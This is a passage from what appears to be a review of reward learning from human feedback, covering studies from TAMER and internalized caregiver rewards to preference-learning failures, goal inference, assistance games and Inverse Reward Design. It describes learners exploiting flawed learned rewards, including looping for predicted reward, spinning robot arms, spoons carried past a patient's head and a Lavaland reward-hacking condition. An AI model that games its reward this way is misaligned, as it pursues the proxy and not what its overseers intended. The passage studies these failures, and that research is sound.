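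In one test, the frog started from each of ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 successfully trained frogs with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Frogs with higher discount factors generally did better in this test.

In the other test, an obstacle filled a cell on the best route, two cells below the water, and the frog had to find a way round:

| Discount factor | Trainers | Successfully trained frogs | Frogs that got round the obstacle |
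|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

No frog with a discount factor below 0.9 succeeded. The poor result at a discount factor of 1 is unsurprising, because the total reward a planner computes for a task that never ends then grows without limit.

The off-route test gives only weak support for Knox and Stone's conclusion that the far-sighted frogs had learned something about the goal itself. The reward model predicted praise along the route but little in cells the frog had never visited. A far-sighted frog in an unfamiliar cell can therefore head for the nearest praised part of the route and follow it to the water without representing the water as a goal. A frog with a discount factor of 0 can't do this, because all moves look equally good to it where the model predicts nothing.

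A blocked route is a harder test, since the praised cells before the obstacle now lead to a dead end. Suppose the way around takes 15 moves that nobody has praised. Any reward after those moves keeps 86 percent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 21 percent at 0.9 and half a percent at 0.7. A frog with a lower discount factor may therefore predict a higher return from staying where it expects praise. The nine frogs that got around the obstacle had a reason to make a long unrewarded trip, which in practice is close to having a goal.

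They also had help from Knox and Stone. The reward model predicts reward from the frog's position and action, without regard to where the action leads, so it would have kept predicting praise for walking into the obstacle. The researchers set the prediction to zero for the two moves that had led into the blocked cell, reasoning that the frog could not know how the trainer would now reward them. That is reasonable, and a model that also took the destination into account would have needed little or no correction. But the change settles a small question about the trainer's intent, which is whether the praise was for the movement or for where it took the frog.

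Knox and Stone note that different discount factors may have led the frogs to spend different amounts of time in the test cells during training, so some may have received feedback there that others never got. The comparison also includes only frogs that passed the training standard, so the groups may differ in their trainers' skill even though trainers were randomly assigned discount factors. Counting every frog that failed in training as a failure in the blocked test gives 9 successes out of 23 at a discount factor of 0.99, 1 of 20 at 0.9 and 1 of 23 at 1. The order is the same, but the pattern is based on eleven successes in one small grid.

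The method is also hard to scale. VI-TAMER could update all 30 cells dozens of times between moves, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. Knox and Stone tried a version that focused its updates on states the frog could soon reach. In the task that restarts at the water, the median number of moves before the frog first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Because all values began at zero and trainers were generous, the frog valued places it had explored above those it hadn't, and stayed near them. For practical use at the time, Knox and Stone recommended learners that ignore future reward.

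Poor planning helped in a later experiment, where episodes could end at either the water or an added pit that counted as failure. Frogs that planned locally were more likely than full planners to complete ten trips to the water, probably because they were worse at finding loops that earned reward.

### A caregiver who leaves

VI-TAMER adapts to a new situation by planning with its model of the environment. A learner without such a model has to practice, which requires a reward. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) examines what happens to such a learner when the person supplying the reward leaves.

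The learner can turn on the spot or step forward on a five-by-five grid, where randomly placed blocks stand in its way. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. The plain learner's success then drops rapidly to zero, because stepping forward is still penalized but no longer leads to a reward, so its best policy is to stay put.

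A second learner trains an extra network while the caregiver is present. The network predicts the caregiver's reward for each action in each state, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call it an *internalized social reward* model. The learner's total reward at each step is

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

where R_e is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of walking), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction takes over when the real reward stops. This learner kept performing the task with no measurable loss.

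In the transfer test, the learner trained for 6,000 episodes on grids with one block, then practiced for another 6,000 on grids with five blocks, using only its internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared it with a copy of the policy frozen after the one-block training and with an "oracle" that practiced on the new grids with the caregiver's real reward. Over ten runs, the learner with the internal reward did significantly better than the frozen policy and did not differ significantly from the oracle. The result was similar on a set of hand-designed grids, except for one that was easy for all three learners.

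The reward model generalized because it was simpler than the policy. A policy has to produce a whole route, and extra blocks change the route. The reward model only has to recognize a step onto the green square, which is the same event whether there is one block or five.

The learners started on the five-block grids with the same training and the same policy, so the whole gap came from 6,000 episodes of practice that the frozen policy never had. The experiment therefore shows that a learned reward can guide practice in a new environment about as well as a caregiver can, which is valuable if no caregiver is available. It doesn't show that a learner with an internal reward is better prepared for that environment before it practices there. A frozen policy would have been a stronger baseline in the first experiment, where the grids stayed the same, because it can't unlearn the task.

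Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also taught a learner to help someone else. A boulder blocked a second player's way to a green square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player reached it. The learner with an internal reward kept clearing the way after the caregiver left. The caregiver had rewarded the outcome itself, but a real parent might well praise the child for moving the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their learner would then take boulder-moving as the goal, and that the learner would need "additional inferential machinery" to recognize it as a means to an end.

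Learners can transfer what they learned to a new situation without modeling the teacher's intent. The frogs did so by using a map to look ahead, and the learner on the grid did so by keeping an objective that it could practice on. Both depended on the predicted reward still favoring the right actions in the new situation.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward model on a twelfth of the data to show how planning on predicted reward can fail. After the caregiver left, the learner reached the green square less and less often, while its internal reward rose. It had learned to move in loops that its reward model scored highly. In the dog experiment, trainers created such loops with their praise. This caregiver had rewarded the learner only for reaching the square, so the loops came from errors in the predicted reward.

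### Accurate predictions that teach the wrong behavior

More data doesn't always fix this. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by how well the policy trained alongside it performs, but *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that some rewards that pass this test fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. These rewards may have corrected one learner's particular mistakes as they arose without ever describing the task.

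*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same check to proxy rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. In most cases, the corrected rewards worked for training new policies. But in a glucose monitoring simulation, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

A flawed reward model can also work after one change to the environment and fail after another. In simple grids, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model to the true reward on an expert's moves. Adding a second goal distorted the model's outputs, but training on them still produced a good policy. If the grid had contained an object that destroys the goal, the same model would have led a learner toward it.

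*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic study of such failures. Its reward models learned from *preferences*, in which a teacher sees two recordings of behavior and picks the better one. The standard method uses the formula that Jeon and colleagues applied to praise and punishment, with the total rewards of the two recordings in place of the actual and expected ones. This is a very simple model of the teacher, which assumes only that the teacher tends to choose the recording with the higher total. A network finds the rewards that best explain the choices, and a robot then maximizes those rewards.

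Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient, and scratching a patient's itch. Each had a known true reward, which a program used to produce 52,326 comparisons. The reward models had all the information they needed.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success when maximizing the learned reward | Success when maximizing the true reward |
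|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing behavior scored higher under the learned reward than the successful behavior did, so the robots did not fail because they were bad at maximizing. In the reaching task, the failing behavior scored about 45 points and the successful behavior scored 3.

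In most of the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it farther in that direction usually meant getting closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. This made almost no difference on recordings like those in the training set, but it encouraged the robot to carry the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in its recordings. It spun far faster than anything in those recordings, so a small error in the reward model became a large error in the predicted reward.

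Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose error involved a relevant one. Random errors in the preferences made the resulting behavior much worse, even though the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model cut success from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, while a robot that maximized the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food either. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for straying from the kind of behavior in the recordings, and performance got worse.

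These results are a reason for caution about reusable objectives, but they don't show that inferring intent works better. Although the teacher's choices in the main tests followed the true reward, the wrong explanation fitted them almost as well as the right one. An intent-inferring learner with the same comparisons would face the same ambiguity. It could do better if it started with the belief that people want food in their mouths, if it stayed uncertain and asked for a comparison that separated the two explanations, or if it learned why the teacher had made each choice.

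### Separating causes from coincidences

Later work has tried to rule out wrong explanations of a trainer's feedback, a familiar problem with language models, where developers train a reward model on people's ratings of answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names length and style as typical features that affect the predicted reward without affecting an answer's true quality. The method in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trains a reward model against an adversary to keep it from relying on the type of prompt when that merely correlates with the ratings.

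*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. A language model identifies the qualities that should matter in an answer. The method then adds pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs that differ only superficially, which it labels as ties. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 percent.

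*Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports a comparable result in robotics and tests reuse directly. It trained reward models on a few demonstrations, then used them to teach robots after the objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint changed. Earlier kinds of reward model failed badly when the scene looked different, while the new one still produced high success rates. A predicted reward can therefore transfer well if its designers keep irrelevant visual details out of it.

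Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, instead gave the learner the teacher's reasons. In their first set of tasks, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training for any one task, the larger cube is always the same color, so a reward model can predict every choice correctly from color alone. Each comparison comes with a short explanation, for example that the cube is larger.

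A language model converts the explanation into a direction in the space where the reward model represents recordings. The method splits each recording's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. In the version that worked best on the cubes, training requires the first part to account for the teacher's choice and pushes the second part to give both recordings the same reward. The representation can still include color, but the reward model is unlikely to use it to explain the preference.

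Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors. On the task of picking up the larger cube, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 98 to 54 percent. Training a single model on two tasks with opposite color patterns raised accuracy to 60 percent, and also training it to predict the reasons raised it to 62. Splitting the representation raised it to 82. When the models worked from camera images, the ordinary model got 17 percent right after the swap, far worse than guessing, because it relied on color. Training on four tasks raised this to 53 percent without the reasons and 96 percent with them.

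The reasons also helped a little on a new task. After training on three other manipulation tasks, reward models judged recordings of a robot picking up an object and placing it somewhere else, with 55 percent accuracy without reasons and 66 percent with them. Teachers don't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the cube-picking task after the color swap was still 78 percent.

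This learner still maximizes a predicted reward, but the teacher's reasons give it evidence about the teacher that choices alone could not. The evidence was unusually good because a program supplied the reasons, and in the cube tasks it always named the feature that had decided the choice. Hwang and colleagues caution that real explanations may be noisy or costly to collect. If a teacher gives a mistaken reason, the same method will train the reward model to rely on the wrong feature.

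## Inferring a goal in one setting and pursuing it in another

In 2014, MacGlashan and colleagues described a household robot that used its trainer's rewards and punishments to infer what its commands meant, rather than learning to predict the rewards. After training in some houses, it carried out new commands in another house. Most later experiments on carrying a goal to a new setting used demonstrations instead of reward and punishment.

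### Learning what a command means

The robot starts with no knowledge of English. A trainer gives it a command such as "take the yellow chair to the red room", and the robot uses the trainer's feedback to work out which task the words describe. Its designers supply a list of the kinds of task it might face, which in the trial were only going to a room and taking an object to a room. Each kind is a reward function with blanks for the room and any object. The second, for example, returns 1 when object *o* is in room *r*. A house with three rooms and two chairs so offers three tasks of the first kind and six of the second.

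Each lesson has five steps:

1. The robot receives a command in a new house and estimates how likely each task is. It starts by giving both kinds of task equal weight, then favors the tasks whose descriptions best fit the words.
2. It plans a solution to every task that is still possible and starts on the likeliest one.
3. After each move, the trainer rewards it, punishes it or does nothing. The robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and changes course if another task overtakes the first.
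4. When the trainer ends the lesson, the robot stores the command with every possible task description, weighting each description by its final probability.
5. It retrains its language model on all the stored lessons, so it begins the next one with a better guess.

The language model is an old machine translation method. It treats a task description as a sentence in a foreign language and learns which English words each term tends to produce. For instance, after training, the term for the robot being in a room was most likely to produce the word "go".

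The training consisted of seven commands in six houses:

| Lesson | Command | Right without needing feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the green room | No |
| 2 | Go to the red room | Yes |
| 3 | Go to the blue room | No |
| 4 | Go to the yellow room | No |
| 5 | Take the blue chair to the yellow room | Yes |
| 6 | Take the purple bag to the blue room | Yes |
| 7 | Take the yellow bag to the red room | Yes |

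MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the success in lesson 2 to luck. The last three lessons were easier than they look. Each house contained only one movable object, so the robot only needed to know that it had to move something and to which room.

The test took place in a seventh house, which contained a purple chair and a blue bag that the robot had never seen. When told to, it moved the chair to the green room and the bag to the yellow room, and it also carried out three commands to go to a room. Each object shared its color with one training object and its shape with another, so a robot that had confused "purple" with "bag" could have failed. But a robot that had learned only the color words, or only the shape words, would also have passed. The three "go" commands repeated training commands word for word in a new house.

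The trial shows that a learner can extract a reusable goal from praise and punishment, but not how well this works for ordinary people, because the only trainer was one of the authors and the teacher model was set to match that author's habits. In a second run, the trainer only punished, and the robot treated silence as approval. It got four of the five test commands right immediately and the fifth after one punishment.

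The result also depended heavily on the list of tasks. The robot never had to consider an aim outside its two categories, and because it plans for every possible task, a long list would soon require too much computation. The experiment also didn't include a signal-maximizing robot trained with the same lessons for comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that a reward model like TAMER's would be hard to connect with language, because its predictions concern particular states and don't describe a task. Later researchers made that connection by giving the reward model the command as an input.

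### Carrying over a goal or a policy

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) directly compared transferring a goal with transferring a policy. Their simulated robot received commands such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed" in 76 houses. Like Ng and Russell, they expected a reward to transfer better than a policy. For example, a fruit bowl detector is a valid reward for the command "go to the fruit bowl" in any house.

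The learner had ten demonstrations of each training task. Its reward model was a neural network that assigned a reward based on the command and the view in four directions. To train it, the program computed the best policy under the current reward and compared it with the demonstrations. The program then raised the reward for what the demonstrator did more often than the policy, and lowered it for what the policy did more often.

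For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a network of nearly the same design to copy the best action in each situation. Another learner used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behavior that passes as the expert's. A final network learned from the true reward, to show what was achievable. The table gives success rates:

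| What the learner carried over | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| A measure of resemblance to the expert (GAIL) | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| A reward inferred from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| A reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The copied policy was already weak in training, so transfer doesn't explain all of its failures. But it kept only about a fifth of its success rate in new houses, while the learner using the inferred reward kept more than half. When the task was to move an object in a new house, the copied policy never succeeded, and the learner using the inferred reward succeeded 32 percent of the time. The GAIL learner matched the inferred-reward learner in training but fell eight points behind in new houses, so imitating an expert and learning its goal can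 produce similar results until the surroundings change.

However, the three reward learners had a large advantage because they used a planner with a complete map of the test house, while the copied policy had to act on its observations. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, success with the inferred reward in new houses dropped to 8.0 percent, about the same as for the copied policy.

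The main problem was exploration. A robot moving at random almost never completes the task, so it almost never finds the reward. Even with the reward fitted to the truth, the robot succeeded only 9.2 percent of the time. Adding hints computed from the correct values raised that rate to 57.5 percent, but with the inferred reward, the same hints raised it to only 14.9 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward contained many small errors. These matter little to a planner with a map, which can also account for the large reward at the goal, but they mislead a learner that hasn't found the goal yet.

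Training on a wider range of goals may also help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) trained a policy and a reward together, using a program that generated new descriptions for existing routes. Their method beat several others by a large margin at following instructions in realistic buildings.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a learner on instructions paired with pictures of the finished arrangement, without demonstrations of how to produce it. One instruction, for example, was to put a red circle directly north of a blue square. A reward model learned to distinguish these pictures from the states the agent reached, and the agent earned reward whenever the model classified the agent's state as a finished example.

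This creates a problem as the agent improves, because more of the states labeled unfinished are actually correct. The method therefore discarded the 75 percent of those states that looked most like successes. With this correction, the agent followed 99.5 percent of instructions.

Bahdanau and colleagues then tested two kinds of transfer. In one, they held back a tenth of the 990 instructions during training, and the agent did as well on these as on the rest. The policy handled these new tasks without further planning or practice. The networks in most of the experiments had one module for each word of the instruction, so they already had a suitable structure for new combinations of familiar words. A learner can take on a new task without planning for an inferred goal if its policy can use the language of the instruction.

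The policy did much worse when red squares were made impossible to move, a change that ruled out some solutions but left nearly every task possible. On instructions that mentioned a red square, its success rate fell from 98 to 52 percent. The agent then practiced in the changed environment, with the old reward model as its only source of reward, and its success rate rose to 69.3 percent. As with the internalized reward that outlasted its caregiver, the gain came from a reward that could guide practice, and the practice took place on the test tasks. No agent practiced with the true reward for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from the reward model.

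One experiment used demonstrations, which show a whole route, and the other used pictures of a finished arrangement, which show the goal itself. Programs generated both without errors, and neither experiment used a trainer's rewards. The results are good evidence for carrying over a goal instead of a policy when the environment changes, but they don't show whether a learner could infer an equally good goal from a trainer's "good" and "bad" feedback.

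### Rewards that depend on the old environment

Bahdanau's reward model scored only the arrangement of the blocks, not how the agent had moved them. This matters because, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a recovered reward can produce perfect behavior in the setting where the learner inferred it and still fail when actions have different consequences.

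The cause is the same potential-based term that makes extra rewards safe. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the learner can't tell from an expert's behavior whether the recovered reward includes such a term. The term makes no difference in the original environment, but it can matter in a new one if the learner stores the total reward by state and action, without recording where the action leads.

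The robot in the hall shows what can go wrong. The true reward is 1 for entering the kitchen, and the values of the corridor, hall and porch are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the potential of each place equals its value, the recovered rewards are:

- Hall to corridor: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- Corridor to kitchen: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- Hall to porch: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09
- Porch to yard, and yard to kitchen: 0

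A robot that maximizes these numbers takes the corridor, as it should. If someone then locks the door between the corridor and the kitchen, trying that door still gives a reward of 0, while going around by the porch gives −0.09. The robot therefore stays at the locked door indefinitely, even though it has a correct map and a reward that explained the expert perfectly.

These numbers are the advantages of each action, which means that the robot has recovered the expert's policy in the form of a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine show that a simple version of their own algorithm does exactly this. Their solution is to learn two functions and add them in a fixed way:

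f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g can depend only on the state. h absorbs the potential-based part, and the learner discards it before moving to a new environment. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state plus a constant.

They also prove that a state-only reward which reproduces optimal behavior in one environment will do so under any other dynamics, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the environment links all its states. Two states are linked if the learner could reach either of them in one step from the same place, or if a chain of such links connects them. For example, a house meets this condition if a robot can get from any room to any other and can always either stay put or move on. It does not if every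 room has a single exit that the robot must take, because the robot then has no choices that could reveal a preference.

In one of the experiments that support this, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall moved from left to right between training and test. The researchers compared their own algorithm with a rival that judged whole routes instead of single steps. Each algorithm learned two rewards, one based only on states and one based on states and actions, and the researchers used each reward to train a new policy in the changed maze. Only the new algorithm's state-only reward produced a policy that consistently reached the goal. With its reward for states and actions, the point went back to the old opening, so retraining alone can't explain the success. The rival failed with both kinds of reward, and it had learned poorly even in the original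 task.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned from demonstrations to run forward. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied with GAIL, which had been nearly perfect on the healthy ant, scored −58.8 and made no progress. When trained on the new algorithm's state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The recovered reward therefore preserved the goal well enough to produce a new gait, but the score was less than half the 315.5 reached by training on the true reward.

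A reward that depends only on states can't express aims that concern actions as well as outcomes, such as getting an errand done with little effort. In tests without any transfer, the state-only version scored 892 on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, against 1,840 for the version that could also reward actions. Demonstrations in a single environment can't show whether the restriction is appropriate, so the designer has to know beforehand whether the teacher's aim concerns actions.

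### Helping to build an unknown house

In all these experiments, the learner found out what to do before it had to act. An assistant, however, has to infer a person's goal while helping with it, and the goal may be new each time. Many robotic assistants avoid this problem by correcting the person's movements without inferring the goal behind them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that such systems may struggle with tasks outside their training data.

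Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a Minecraft assistant that infers the player's goal. The player is building a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player does. There are more than 10^400 possible plans and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are invalid at any given moment.

This is an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. Here, placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point and doing so incorrectly loses 1. During training, a program simulates the human, and the assistant's work is scored against the real plan. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an important difference from training on human ratings, because the assistant can't raise its score by fooling anyone into approving of bad work.

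The first attempt used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy directly from the score. The assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong, although in principle it could have learned to infer the plan and earned more points. Even the best of many variants placed only 7 percent of the house.

A new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of its network, trained on the real plans, predicts which block belongs at each location. Another part predicts the human's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to explore what might happen after each possible move. In 1,000 test games with new houses, the simulated human needed 200 actions per game when working alone, 191 with the best PPO assistant and 158 with AssistanceZero, which built 27 percent of the house itself.

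Predicting the plan was not enough on its own. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the best PPO assistant to predict the plan too, the share of the house it built fell from 7 to 3 percent. AssistanceZero also needed a memory of earlier moves and contributed nothing without one. Both results suggest that the gain came from accumulating evidence about the goal and using it to plan actions.

They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot, again on new houses and with a more realistic simulated human:

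| Assistant | Actions the simulated human needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human will do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Predictor further trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator learned from only nine games with a single experienced player, while AssistanceZero practiced against a simulator that scored every block. The two therefore differed in training data as well as in aims. The comparison also leaves out the learner that matters most here, one trained to maximize people's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear how anyone would rate a step to the left against a step up.

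Sixteen people then each built a house that the assistant had never seen. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7, and an expert human 4.0.

Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Breaking a block is close to punishment, and the assistant treated it as evidence about the intended height of the wall rather than as feedback on that block alone. Ho and colleagues had expected this kind of inference from a learner that treats feedback as communication, although this assistant learned it from a simulator.

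The results also depended on the simulated human used in training. Simulated humans that built each house nearly optimally predicted real players poorly, and assistants trained with them generally did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best simulated human combined imitation of real players with some planning. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and fitted the same small grid, so the experiment shows transfer to new but similar goals and doesn't test transfer to a different kind of environment.

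### Acting on several guesses

The household robot of 2014 always pursued the single likeliest task. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, tested whether an assistant does better if it keeps several possibilities in play. They trained a small language model to watch someone do household chores and list the goals that might explain the person's actions, with a probability q for each. No one told it the correct goals during training. Its reward was

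Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions | goalᵢ) · P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first sum is larger when more probability goes to plausible goals that make the person's actions likely, and the second is larger when the probability is spread more evenly across goals. For a fixed list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. A planner then chooses how to help, taking all the listed goals into account.

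In apartments not used in training, the assistant helped a simulated person finish 19.1 percent faster, compared with 2.3 percent for the same language model before training. When the assistant had only one goal on its list, the speedup was 10.3 percent. Removing the second sum cut the speedup to 5.2 percent, because the model became confident too early. With 12 real people, the speedup was 19.7 percent.

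A learner trained to infer intent can also learn shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could earn a high reward by inferring a goal that includes every object in the home, since anything the person picked up would then fit. They prevent this by having a language model check whether each goal makes sense. Without the check, the speedup fell to 17.0 percent.

Sometimes the difficulty is how the assistant interprets the evidence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B. After two blocks, the next one must go at the side to make A, but the side and the top are equally good for B. A robot that assumes the person is simply building efficiently will consider a block at the side twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot initially gave A probability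 b, it will raise that to 2b/(1 + b) after seeing the person place a block at the side.

When b is 0.3, that comes to only 0.46, so the robot completes B. A block on top would also have led to B, so the person can't get shape A whatever they do.

The robot can solve this by assuming that the person chooses moves with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side suggests that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal after a single move. Other researchers worry that such a robot will make mistakes if people don't choose their moves so carefully. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot will still respond more readily to what people do, which makes it easier to redirect.

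Optimal strategies for assistance games are usually too hard to compute, so theoretical work tends to focus on special cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games in which the person acts on private information and the assistant responds to that action.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending their approach to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when the request was unclear. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training of this kind, with the users' goals drawn from real conversations. It also warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing language model may see only a narrow range of the conversations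 people have, and so may fail to generalize to real users.

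## Treating a written reward function as evidence about the designer's aim

A programmer who writes a reward function also gives a learner feedback, all in advance. The learner can maximize the function as written or treat it as evidence about what the programmer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops the second approach and tests it on a severe form of transfer, in which the new environment contains something absent from training.

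In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, then deploys the robot, which comes across lava. Alice's function is a *proxy reward*, a written reward that stands in for her intended objective. It doesn't penalize lava, because she never thought about it.

A robot that maximizes the proxy treats this omission as deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead want it to interpret the reward as people interpret a sentence in context. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since the speaker could have said "all". The robot can likewise consider why Alice wrote this reward rather than another, given the maps she had in mind.

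### From a reward function to a belief about the aim

The robot describes a route by its features, φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain. A reward function is a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature, and a route's reward w·φ is the sum of each count times its weight. The robot assumes that Alice chose her proxy with probability

P(proxy | w, training map) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

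Here w holds the weights of her intended objective, and φ̃ is the average features of the routes the robot would take on the training map if it maximized the proxy. A proxy therefore becomes exponentially more likely the better the resulting behavior serves the intended objective on that map. β measures how good Alice is at choosing. Z(w) adds up exp(β · w·φ̃′) over every proxy she could have written, where φ̃′ is the behavior that proxy would produce. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about her aim:

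P(w | proxy, training map) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one over four cells of grass and one over eight cells of dirt. Alice's proxy subtracts 1 point per dirt cell and 3 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route. The robot considers two possible aims. Both subtract 1 point per dirt cell, but one subtracts 3 per grass cell because Alice minds the robot crossing grass, and the other subtracts 1 because she doesn't. To keep the sum short, suppose she had only two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and that β is 0.5.

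If Alice minds grass, her proxy earned −8 and the alternative would have earned −12, so she had an 88 percent chance of choosing her proxy. If she doesn't mind grass, the alternative would have earned −4, and she had only a 12 percent chance of choosing her proxy. A robot that started out treating the two aims as equally likely now assigns an 88 percent probability to her minding grass. The dirt route earns −8 under both aims, so the inference comes entirely from Z(w), which depends on what the alternative would have earned.

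Z(w) also makes the method hard to compute. For each term, the robot must solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under a different proxy, and real-valued weights can take infinitely many values. The robot can't drop Z(w) as a constant, because it differs between candidate aims.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, plans once for each and reuses the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the routes the robot could take. In effect, the robot treats the behavior that Alice's proxy produces in training as if she had demonstrated it, and infers a reward from it as in inverse reinforcement learning. The more reliable the robot assumes Alice is as a designer, the more demonstrations it treats that behavior as representing.

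No training route contains lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the exponent and in every term of Z(w), and has no effect on either. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava don't depend on its beliefs about grass and dirt, reading the proxy doesn't change its beliefs about lava.

### Meeting lava

On a new map, a short route to the target crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, and a long one crosses eight cells of dirt. The proxy has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally scores the short route at −2 and the long one at −8, and takes the short route through the lava.

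An inferring robot might think it equally likely that each cell of this unknown terrain is worth −10, 0 or +10:

| True worth of each unknown cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | +18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |

If the robot maximizes its expected reward, it walks into the lava too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which discards the uncertainty the robot computed. Their robot instead samples weights from its beliefs and looks for the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the long route, at −8 compared with −22 for the route through the lava.

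They tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot perceives | Why a literal robot may enter lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A label for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Labels from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
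| Raw observations | 50 measurements per cell and no labels | A reward fitted to grass, dirt and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier may take lava for the target |

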